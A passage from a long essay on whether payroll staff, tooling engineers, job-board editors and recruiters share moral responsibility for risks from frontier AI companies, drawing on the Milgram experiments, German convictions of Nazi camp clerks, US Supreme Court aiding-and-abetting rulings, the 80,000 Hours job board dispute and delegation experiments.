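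The last of these doubts matters most here, because a subject who thought the shocks were fake had no responsibility to shift to the man at the switch. Disbelief would have raised obedience in both versions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, unless watching another volunteer calmly press the switches made the scene harder to believe. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports another awkward result. When Milgram asked subjects to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering by percentage, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They may have felt differently during the experiment.

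Compliance itself does not seem to be an artefact of Milgram's methods. In Grzyb and Dolinski's shortened version in Poland, 36 of 40 people went on to 150 volts, where the procedure ended. This was a gentler test than Milgram's because the learner didn't make his final demand to be let out.

Even at face value, the Milgram variation shows how people behave, not how responsible they are. The participant read out the questions that the learner got wrong, and he could hear the screams. He contributed more directly than a payroll administrator does and had much better evidence of harm. If most people in his position felt that the matter was out of their hands, an administrator's feeling that she isn't involved is weak evidence that she isn't.

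An administrator at an AI company is under much less pressure to continue than Milgram's subjects were. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of about 55% of those subjects continued to the end of the experiment when stopping required an open clash with the experimenter, and about 11% did when it didn't. An administrator who has doubts can apply for a job at a hospital without clashing with anybody.

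### Clerks at Nazi camps

German courts have had to decide whether office work can make someone an accessory to murder. Under German law, an accessory is someone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime. The help must advance the crime in some way, but the crime need not have depended on it.

In the first Frankfurt Auschwitz trial, which ended in 1965, the prosecutor Fritz Bauer wanted the court to treat the camp as a single programme of murder and everyone who helped run it as a participant. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, rejected that approach in 1969 and required prosecutors to show that a defendant had concretely advanced the killings. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, even a doctor who only treated the guards would be guilty of aiding murder, which they thought clearly wrong. For decades afterwards, prosecutors seldom charged camp staff whom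 they could not link to particular deaths.

The approach began to change in 2011, when a Munich court convicted John Demjanjuk, a former guard at the Sobibor extermination camp, without proof that he had taken part in any specific killing. He died before the Federal Court could rule on his appeal. The court got another chance to rule on the issue with the case of Oskar Gröning, an SS man who had counted and sorted the money the SS took from people arriving at Auschwitz and sent it to Berlin. He had also guarded luggage on the ramp where the trains came in. Prosecutors in Frankfurt had dropped a case against him in 1985.

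In July 2015 a court in Lüneburg convicted Gröning, then 94, as an accessory to the murder of at least 300,000 people and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge covered about eight weeks in 1944, when the SS deported Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz and killed most of them on arrival. The Federal Court upheld the conviction in 2016. It held that by guarding the luggage he had helped to keep new arrivals unaware of what awaited them. It also held that the leaders could order the operation only because they had an organised staff of willing and obedient subordinates, and that Gröning had helped them by doing his job as part of that staff. The court didn't formally abandon its 1969 ruling, since it had linked him to a specific operation, but its new reasoning could apply to many more of the camp's office staff. He died in 2018 before starting his sentence.

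Irmgard Furchner did purely clerical work, taking dictation and handling correspondence for the commandant of the Stutthof camp near Danzig. She was his secretary from June 1943 to April 1945, when she was 18 and 19. In December 2022 a court in Itzehoe convicted her as an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders. A juvenile chamber heard the case because of her age at the time, and it gave her a two-year suspended sentence. The judges found that the commandant's office was central to running the camp and that she knew prisoners were being murdered there. They also found that her typing helped the camp's leaders practically and that her reliability as a subordinate gave them psychological support.

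Her lawyers argued on appeal that this was ordinary secretarial work, much like her earlier job at a bank. German law gives some protection to ordinary professional services, but the Federal Court held in August 2024 that it didn't cover her. When a helper knows that the people she serves are set on committing a crime, her work is no longer ordinary and becomes a way of siding with them. The court upheld her conviction without proof that any particular letter had led to any particular death.

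The Gröning and Furchner cases have very little in common with work at an AI company. The camps' leaders were murdering people throughout the time the clerks worked there, and the courts found that the clerks knew. An AI company is a lawful business that may never cause a catastrophe, and informed people disagree about how likely one is. The clerks' guilt therefore implies nothing about the guilt of an AI company's administrators. But the rulings are good reasons to reject the idea that clerical work is by its nature too ordinary to count as help. They also support the view that staff can help an organisation by being reliably available to it, even if nobody can trace a result to a single task.

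The German rule on ordinary services also gives AI companies' staff a defence. Courts normally don't treat a helper as an accessory if she merely thinks someone might use her services for a crime, unless the risk is so obvious that she is in effect backing a person who is plainly inclined to commit one. An administrator who believes the warnings thinks a catastrophe is possible, but nobody she works for is trying to cause it. A moral judgement could be stricter, because someone can be reckless about a harm that nobody wants, but it would have to rest on the size of the risk and not on any likeness to Furchner.

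### How far the excuses go

The argument that payroll is a generic service is strongest when a company does many different things, since payroll supports all of them. It helps the administrator if the only wrong is one reckless release, but much less if the wrong is developing frontier models at all, because that is the company's main business. The guards' doctor in the 1969 ruling seems innocent if one thinks of the guards as ordinary patients, but much less so if one remembers that his care kept them fit for duty. The administrator's position is far better than his, but it too depends on what the organisation mainly does.

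Economic need gives support staff a reason to do the work, but they have still helped the company. That reason is stronger for a cleaner with few other job offers than for a fundraiser whom several industries would hire. 80,000 Hours notes that pay at AI companies is often high enough to make leaving difficult, but giving up an unusually good salary is different from being unable to pay the rent. An administrator's skills are in demand everywhere, so she could usually leave without much hardship, which weakens her appeal to need. For the same reason, the company could easily replace her, so her leaving would achieve little.

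These considerations suggest that upkeep involves slight complicity at most, even for someone who believes the danger is real. They do much less to excuse the fundraiser, the lobbyist or the lawyer who clears a release. The company can't simply buy their work from another supplier, and the work is specific to what the company wants to build. These staff also tend to know more, because presenting an AI company to investors or legislators requires learning what it plans to do.

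Support staff can also argue that they have little say, which is nearly always true of them individually but less true of them as a group. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and they must have included many people outside research. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. For a few days the staff had more power over who ran the company than its board did, though it is not clear that they used it to make AI safer. 80,000 Hours sees the episode as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first.

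80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* counts operations staff among the frontier company employees who have rare influence that may soon disappear. It reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and received clarifications and commitments in response. Support staff such as payroll administrators can sign a letter to the board even though nobody consults them before releasing a model. In 2023, OpenAI's board could not ignore a letter that nearly all employees had signed.

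## Tooling engineers

Some tooling engineers can also say that they provide an ordinary service, because hospitals and banks run the same software as AI companies. The strength of this defence depends on the tool, and it isn't available to an engineer who maintains the scheduler for a frontier company's training runs.

### From libraries to agents

The tools below are listed roughly from the most general to those most closely tied to powerful models. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself once someone gives it a goal.

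| Tool | Who else uses it | What its maker can control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A free library for arithmetic on large tables of numbers | Weather forecasters, banks, students | What goes into the next version, but not who downloads it |
| A cloud service that rents out computers | Shops, governments, film studios | Which customers to accept, and on what terms |
| Training infrastructure inside a frontier company | Almost nobody | Which jobs it will run, within limits that managers set |
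| A coding agent that the company's researchers use | Often many outside programmers too | What the agent may do, and for whom |

If a volunteer makes the library 1% faster, forecasters and banks get most of the benefit and model builders get some of it. If the scheduler engineer saves 1% of the company's chip time, all of the benefit goes to building models. His work is more specific to AI, so it is more likely to end up in a dangerous system if the company builds one.

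Complicity depends on how specific each piece of work is, because general products can have very specific parts. If the library volunteer adds a feature for splitting one training run across 50,000 chips, only a handful of companies could want it. A cloud provider serves all kinds of customers, but it may also build a data centre for one AI developer and send its own engineers to tune the machines.

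Responsibility also depends on whether a contributor keeps control over how the work is used. The volunteer gives up control by publishing the feature under a licence that lets anyone use it, so he should be judged only on what he knew when he published it. The cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, so if it learns something alarming about the developer in March and is still supplying the developer in June, it is also responsible for what it supplied in between.

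An engineer's employer is a poor guide to how much the engineer contributes to a model. Suppose one engineer maintains a frontier company's system for booking meeting rooms, while another, at a small outside contractor, writes the code that keeps the company's largest training run going when chips fail. The contractor's engineer contributes far more to the model. Being on the company's staff doesn't change what an engineer's software does, but it can still matter to complicity, because employees learn more about the company's plans and, on Kutz's account, take part in its project.

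### Uses a maker can foresee

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold that people are responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. Makers of general tools often say that they never meant anyone to use them for harm, but Trusilo and Danks reject this defence for developers whose civilian AI systems end up in armed conflict.

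In one example, an evil entity has built a machine that kills a random person if somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A man who has never heard of the machine and happens to breathe at that rate causes a death, but he isn't to blame, because he had no way of expecting it. If he throws a rock at someone's head, he is to blame even if he refuses to think about what will happen, because blame depends on what he could have foreseen.

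Trusilo and Danks think that nearly everyone who designs, builds, sells or buys AI can foresee its use in conflict, because the same system can do so many things. For example, the software company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, though there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks assign responsibility provisionally, and developers can reduce or remove theirs by acting against the harmful uses. Developers could compare how novices and experts perform with the system's help, to see how much it would strengthen an untrained attacker. They could put a hidden mark in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that investigators can trace a copy to its developer. They could also monitor use and report what they find.

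Foreseeability alone would make too many people complicit. Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that nobody blames hammer manufacturers for assaults, and they answer that AI is different because it improves so many other technologies. But every hammer manufacturer can foresee that some customer will use a hammer in an assault. If that were enough, the volunteers who maintain the arithmetic library would be responsible for its use in missiles as well as in weather forecasts. A better test would also depend on how likely the harmful use is, how much the tool contributes to it, and how easily the maker could prevent it.

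That last question matters most for a tooling engineer, because he usually has some say in how his tool works. He could propose that the scheduler block any run above a certain size until a named member of the safety team approves it. This would count in his favour, though it would not absolve him, to use Trusilo and Danks's word, of his part in the models that the company does train.

### What American law asks of a supplier

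The US Supreme Court has considered in several cases when a supplier becomes an accomplice to its customers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for aiding and abetting it. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, they took aiding and abetting to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." The companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS content to some users, but the algorithms treated it the same as any other content.

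Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Mexican government argued that American gun manufacturers had knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over the misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales, for instance by aiding and abetting illegal ones. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints at length, explained what the law requires beyond supplying a general product:

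- The supplier must normally have helped with specific wrongful acts. If the charge is that it helped with a whole category of misconduct, its help must have been "pervasive, systemic, and culpable."
- It must usually have done something, because failing to act rarely counts unless the supplier had a separate duty to act.
- It must have done more than sell goods on the open market, even if it knew that some buyers would misuse them. A merchant becomes liable by promoting the crime and making it his own.

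Kagan contrasted the gun manufacturers with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

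Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* quotes a thought experiment from the lower court that had sided with Mexico. A manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer stand side by side at the border and pass ten guns along the row to ten customers, eight of whom are well-known agents of a cartel. The manufacturer then adjusts its advertising to appeal to the cartel and repeatedly supplies more guns. The judges thought that this manufacturer would be an accomplice and that Mexico had alleged something fairly similar. The Supreme Court didn't think so, because real manufacturers sell to independent distributors and Mexico had given no reason to believe that they paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down." So the courts disagreed less about the manufacturers' distance from the cartel than about what they knew and did.

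In March 2026 the Court took a similar view of copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Jones Day (2026) reports that the internet provider Cox had received more than 163,000 notices about customers' infringements in two years. The Court held that knowing about infringement was not enough to make Cox liable. Cox would also have had to encourage the infringement or offer a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

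Under these tests, the makers of all four tools in the table are probably not liable. Training a frontier model isn't a crime, so helping with it isn't abetting, and if a terrorist misused the finished model, the toolmakers would be at least two steps removed from the misuse. But some resemble the pharmacy more than Twitter. For example, a cloud provider that builds a data centre around one developer, gives it special prices and helps to speed up its largest run can't claim to treat it like any other customer.

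These rulings also don't show that an engineer's work is morally innocent. The Court was deciding when to make suppliers pay for other people's crimes, and it worried about making ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. In the gun case it was also interpreting a statute Congress had passed to protect the industry. Kagan acknowledged that a failure to act may be "in some sense blameworthy" without amounting to aiding and abetting, and she called what Mexico had plausibly alleged about sales to offenders "a lesser wrong".

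Lawmakers can also prohibit more remote kinds of help. A different anti-terrorism provision forbids "material support" for terrorist groups, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court held that it covers help with a group's peaceful and lawful activities. The Court reasoned that such help frees up resources for violence and gives the group legitimacy. If that reasoning applied to AI companies, it would cover payroll administrators as well as tooling engineers.

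The rulings still help with the moral question because they identify facts that separate a supplier from a participant, such as special treatment, encouragement, design for the harmful use and continuing after a specific warning. But they offer little guidance on recklessness, which is the more plausible accusation against someone who helps an AI company take risks with other people's lives.

### Tools that serve safety and capability at once

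The comparison of tools so far assumes that one can separate a tool's contribution to more powerful models from its contribution to safer ones. This can be difficult, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one in each pair. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

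The researchers who developed this method wanted AI systems to pursue aims that people can recognise but can't easily write down. The method also made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its ordinary GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year the company used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race in AI. An engineer who maintains the software for comparing answers therefore helps the company both to train its model to refuse a bomb-maker's request and to sell that model.

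A tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally can still do harm. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous systems will arrive in 8 years, the techniques for controlling them in 10, and the laws for regulating them in 7. A tool that makes all research 20% faster brings the dangerous systems forward to 6.7 years from now and the control techniques to 8.3. The techniques still arrive too late, and now the laws do too, because the tool doesn't speed up legislation. If the tool instead made only safety research 30% faster, the techniques would be ready in 7.7 years, shortly before the dangerous systems. These figures are invented, but they show why an engineer should ask what his tool speeds up more, and what it doesn't speed up at all.

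One critic in the AI safety movement applies the charge of entanglement to the companies' safety teams as well as to particular methods. He argues that companies can use their safety research to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers who then work on more powerful models. He also thinks safety staff who can't keep up with the growth of the models have a nearly ceremonial role. Engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first deciding narrowly what it is for, who will use it and where. He doubts companies trying to build a system that does everything for everyone would accept such limits.

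Others in the movement reply that the research is far from obviously ceremonial. Even if it were, worried employees could learn what the company was doing, influence the capabilities researchers they have lunch with, and keep a record of warnings that managers ignored. If the company became flagrantly reckless, they could blow the whistle, which outsiders can't do. The critic agreed that whistleblowing would make the difference, but doubted that the staff would ever do it. The public warnings from Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026 are some evidence against that doubt, although they didn't reveal any malpractice. His point about reputation is harder to answer, since a company can benefit from looking careful even if its safety research is excellent.

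The replies are better defences of a safety researcher than of a tooling engineer. An engineer whose tools serve both safety and capabilities research could also blow the whistle, but in the meantime capabilities researchers benefit from his repairs every day.

### When the tool does the research

AI agents now do much of the work that people once did to get from a tool to a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. LeMagIT reported the figure in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

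Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work. The company proposed this measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with others on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power, and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

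One incident at Anthropic closely resembles the hypothetical engineer's work on the scheduler. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and within about two hours Claude had traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. If agents can do such repairs, less depends on the person who maintains the scheduler and more on the people who maintain the agents.

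Suppose a fix makes the agents 1% more productive. If they lead 1% of the research, the fix raises the company's total research output by about 0.01%. If they lead 26%, it raises output by about 0.26%, which at a company with 1,000 researchers is like hiring two or three more. The calculation ignores bottlenecks such as scarce chips. It also ignores the help that agents already gave in February with work that people led, so the real change since then is smaller. But a tooling engineer may now affect the research more than many researchers do.

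There are also fewer human decisions between the maintainer's work and the result. A researcher who used an ordinary library chose the experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the output, and she could have stopped at any point. If she uses an agent, she may only set the goal. Distance by itself doesn't reduce responsibility, but each decision she used to make was a chance to notice a danger. In Gardner's account, accomplices contribute through another responsible person's wrong, and an AI agent is presumably not a responsible person. If an agent does something dangerous while pursuing a harmless goal, the people around it are responsible, including whoever gave it access to the machines.

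It is unclear how much the agents speed up the research. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

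METR's staff could see internal evidence while preparing the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Engineers who maintain the agents can therefore know things about the pace of AI development that the public can't, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

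Tooling engineers may still know little about the code they approve. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code, and the company expects human review to become a bottleneck if agents produce code faster than people can read it. Another copy of Claude already checks proposed changes. In a retrospective test, this automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. An engineer who approves changes unread because he can't keep up is responsible for approving them and can't use his ignorance of their contents as an excuse.

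Maintaining the agents also helps safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another test that month, Claude made the code for training a small model run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The person who maintains the agents can't choose to help only safety research or only model training, because managers and researchers decide what the agents work on.

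### Whose mission it is

An engineer at a frontier company might say he just builds features and the company's larger aims are not his. How plausible this is depends partly on the company's other work. At a large technology company that also sells maps and office software, he can work for years on products that have little to do with powerful AI. An engineer at a small firm that makes customer service software may use AI every day without trying to advance it.

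The claim that a tooling engineer's work never advanced the company's central aim is much less plausible at a company that exists to develop AI. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Engineers at such companies also tend to have a lot of freedom to choose their work, so it is hard for them to say that they were simply assigned to products.

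If an engineer sincerely rejects the mission, only his intentions change. Kutz would probably hold him less accountable for that reason, like the engineer at the landmine company, but his repair to the scheduler contributes just as much to the next model.

The way companies treat engineers may encourage them to think of the mission as somebody else's concern. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that AI developers are central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and examines the excuses that come with "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems answerable for it. The article also finds, from existing studies, that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. However, they lack a strong professional community where they could bring a doubtful decision for scrutiny.

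The software engineer Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, is less sympathetic. Writing after Coxon's resignation, Antonin tells engineers who stay for the salary to admit it, and asks those who say they can change things from the inside to show what they have changed. The second demand is fair, and a tooling engineer can meet it more easily than most of his colleagues. For example, he could point to a scheduler that won't start a large run without the safety team's approval.

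## Job boards, recruiters and career advisers

A tooling engineer can build a safety check into his scheduler, but the editor of a job board can affect a model only through the free choices of a reader who applies and a company that hires him. Still, an editor with thousands of readers can be fairly sure that some will apply, even if she can't say who. An engineer who tells a friend about a vacancy may bring his company one applicant in ten years.

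Intermediaries also differ in whom they work for. A headhunter works for the employer, and a career adviser works for the job seeker. A job board editor works mainly for readers but gives employers free publicity. All three help the employer by influencing applicants, and such influence is one of the recognised routes to complicity.

80,000 Hours runs a job board, recruits for other organisations and gives career advice. According to its *Work with us*, over 10 million people have read its material and more than 3,000 have told it that they significantly changed their career plans as a result. In August 2026 De Santis, who was recruiting for the charity, reported that its headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. Of the three services, the job board has caused the most argument.

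### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (February 2024), Remmelt Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours was sending idealistic people to OpenAI and Anthropic for jobs that had little to do with safety. Some looked to him like lobbying and others like engineering support, and his examples included IT support, prompt engineering and product research. Clicking on a listing took readers straight to the company's own page, and Ellen doubted that many had first read 80,000 Hours' long article about the risks of working there. When he had raised this by email nine months earlier, staff removed one vacancy because it looked more like capabilities work than it had when they first listed it.

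Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The charity's article explained that they would gain skills, contacts and a good reputation. A colleague added that links to the article had disappeared from the listings by accident. Staff restored the links and took down the prompt engineering job.

In July 2024 the forum writer Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Raemon would have removed Anthropic too, but thought the case for that was less clear. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team working on the control of superintelligence. According to Raemon, it provided nowhere near that much, and it disbanded the team when Jan Leike left. It had also made departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some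 people might still do good there if they understood the company's culture and had a plan for dealing with it, but thought a job board was a poor way to find them.

Conor Barnes, who managed the board, agreed with much of this and had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said the board gave job-seekers access to posts where they could work on an important problem or prepare to do so, and did not endorse organisations. After the news about OpenAI's conduct, he had cut the company's listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs it advertised. He argued that even a reckless company doesn't want its models to leak to competitors, and that the world is better off if they don't leak.

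Raemon then asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI used the word "alignment" for work that only improved its products, and guessed a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was of this kind. Barnes relied mainly on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he did not expect to be outright lies. He would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or whose stated goal became less concerned with safety. This is a real test, but a slow one, because a team could hire the board's readers for a year before failing it.

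Much of the argument was about warning labels. Raemon drafted a notice telling applicants to judge for themselves whether a job did more good than harm, and Barnes revised the existing notice. One person proposed replacing OpenAI's name in the search results with "Harmful frontier AI Lab", which others found needlessly hostile. Another wanted to split the board in two, with one part for organisations the charity was happy to endorse and a larger part, preferably under another name, for any job that might be useful. One commenter compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useful only if it can give bad ratings. Another thought warnings might backfire, since readers could infer that a careful charity would list such a dangerous job only if it were extraordinarily valuable.

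The rating agency comparison is the most useful of these because it suggests what a label should contain. Applicants would learn much more from a notice that the previous safety team never got the computers OpenAI had promised than from general advice to be careful. Nobody in the dispute had evidence about how readers interpret a listing. The participant who wanted to split the board said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users thought a listing endorsed the company.

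80,000 Hours was telling readers by June 2026 that a listing on its job board means "we endorse the role, not the organisation". Its staff normally look at a vacancy for less than a minute if they already know the organisation and the type of job. The published rules contain no limits for particular companies, so it is unclear from them whether Barnes's 2024 restriction on OpenAI still applies. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. About 88% of users were already clicking only or mostly on AI-related jobs.

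### Informing, recommending and recruiting

The 80,000 Hours job board recommends the jobs it lists, because its staff choose what to include. A website that automatically copied every vacancy in the industry would not imply approval of any of them. In August 2026 80,000 Hours' *Jobs* page still described the vacancies as "Handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, which makes it hard to deny that the board recommends them. Staff exclude jobs below a certain standard, and the manager defended this in July 2026 because it gives "clarity for our audience about what we think the best options are". They also use their own ratings to order some of each day's listings. Barnes's 2024 description of the board as a way of giving people access to jobs was too modest, and the current rule that a listing endorses the role is more candid.

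One critic argued in 2024 that a careers charity's listing for a job at OpenAI could hardly work except as an endorsement. On this view, OpenAI is so famous that anyone who first hears of its jobs from the charity is unlikely to contribute much to safety. The listing would mostly affect people who already know of the company and are hesitating, and it would reassure them because a charity they trust had approved the job. However, a security engineer may have heard of OpenAI without knowing that one of its hundreds of openings suits him, or that the job matters. The listing would help him, but it would do so because someone had selected that job, so this reply defends recommending jobs rather than merely informing people of them.

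Endorsing a role without endorsing the organisation is also harder than the rule suggests. A safety researcher can achieve little at a company that ignores its safety team or denies it computing power, so recommending the job requires some trust in the company. Recommending a security job requires much less, because even a reckless company has its own reasons to guard its models. Barnes's restriction to security and direct safety work is therefore better justified for security jobs than for safety jobs. The case for Ellen's examples was weaker still, because someone doing IT support at an AI company helps it immediately, while the benefit lies mostly in what that person might do later. Within six months of Hilton's reply, the charity's own guide was warning readers against most jobs that help these companies only indirectly.

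A headhunter recruits in the ordinary sense. At 80,000 Hours, hiring managers describe the person they want, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines the list. De Santis describes the charity's clients as organisations focused on making advanced AI go well, but doesn't name them. A headhunter who does this work for a frontier company shares its goal of filling the post, so on Kutz's account she takes part in its hiring, while an editor who copies vacancies onto a job board does not. She may still make little difference to whether the post is filled. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, but roughly half of the people employers eventually hired after its searches were never in the database, so many employers find somebody without its help.

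A career adviser, unlike the editor of a job board, can ask each person what would make him resign and whether he could afford to. If Raemon is right that people can do good at OpenAI only if they understand it well and have a plan, an adviser can sometimes responsibly recommend a job there that an editor should leave off the board. The adviser also has less excuse if she recommends the job to someone unsuited to it, because her client trusted her judgement about him in particular and she had the chance to find out.

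### What one listing adds

Suppose that 1,000 people read a listing for a capabilities job on a job board, 20 of them apply, and the company hires two. Ten of the applicants, including one of the two hired, would have found the vacancy without the board. The board's editor may still have contributed to that person's decision to apply, but omitting the listing would have affected only the other hire.

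The company would probably have filled the post anyway, so the listing adds only a fraction of a worker. If that fraction is a third, a hire who is 10% more productive than the people he displaces adds 0.43 of an ordinary researcher's work, or about 1.7 years of it if he stays for four years.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the fraction is a tenth, the listing adds 0.8 years of research, and if it is 0.8, as it might be for scarce specialists, it adds 3.6 years. If the new employee would otherwise have joined a rival, the industry gains much less. Most listings will also lead to no hires. But if the editor publishes 200 a year and only one in 20 does as well as this one, she still adds about 17 years of research, though each listing may have taken her only a minute.

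Defenders of the board reply that its readers care about safety. A commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that even a capabilities researcher who worries about extinction does good, because he takes a place that would otherwise go to somebody who isn't worried. Replacement strengthens this argument, because it reduces the harm much more than the benefit. In the example, the newcomer adds only 0.43 of a researcher's work and displaces two thirds of a person. If a quarter of the people he displaces would have been equally worried, the number of worried staff rises by 1 − (0.67 × 0.25), or 0.83. The benefit then outweighs the harm if a worried employee does more than about half (0.43/0.83) as much good in a year as an ordinary researcher's work does harm.

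Nobody knows whether such employees do that much good. Colleagues may listen to them, and some staff did warn the public in 2026, but a worried researcher still spends most of his week making models more capable, and he may stop worrying. 80,000 Hours itself warns that working at a harmful organisation can change a person's values, and Ellen thought long hours among well-paid colleagues harmed people's judgement about safety. If half of the worried staff lost their concern soon after joining, those who kept it would have to do about as much good as an ordinary researcher does harm.

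With the same figures, a listing for a safety job adds only 0.43 of a safety researcher, and some of that work may improve capabilities too. Defenders who discount the harm of a capabilities listing because the company would have filled the job anyway have to discount the benefit of a safety listing for the same reason.

Ellen thought this way of counting missed the point. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending jobs at the companies and explained why, a whole community would realise that the work was harmful. He also said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. Whether that would be better depends on whether ability or lack of scruple does more damage, as with George and the more zealous chemist. His first argument is stronger, because the charity decides on a policy for the whole board, and withdrawing every listing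 with an explanation could affect people who would never have applied for any of the jobs. But it might only send applicants to the companies' own websites, and neither side had evidence about which was more likely.

### Blaming people who act through others

Most people would probably blame the editor less than they would blame an executive or somebody who did the harm directly. Economists and psychologists have studied similar judgements in the laboratory. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

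Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting the victims punish. In their main experiment, 144 students played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, or give himself and the second player nine each and the other two one each. He could also let the second player choose the split. One of the last two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. First players who chose the unequal split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they handed over the decision and the second player chose the unequal split, they lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them handed over the decision when punishment was possible and only 17% when it wasn't.

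Some of this leniency is reasonable. Of the 20 second players who got the decision, 12 chose the equal split, so a first player who delegated was taking a 40% risk of an unfair result, which is not as bad as choosing it. In another version, the first player could leave the decision to a computerised die with the same 40% chance of an unfair result. When the die came up unfair, he lost 2.98 points, against 4.64 for choosing the unequal split himself. So the victims blamed him much more for leaving the decision to a die than for leaving it to another person, although the risk was the same.

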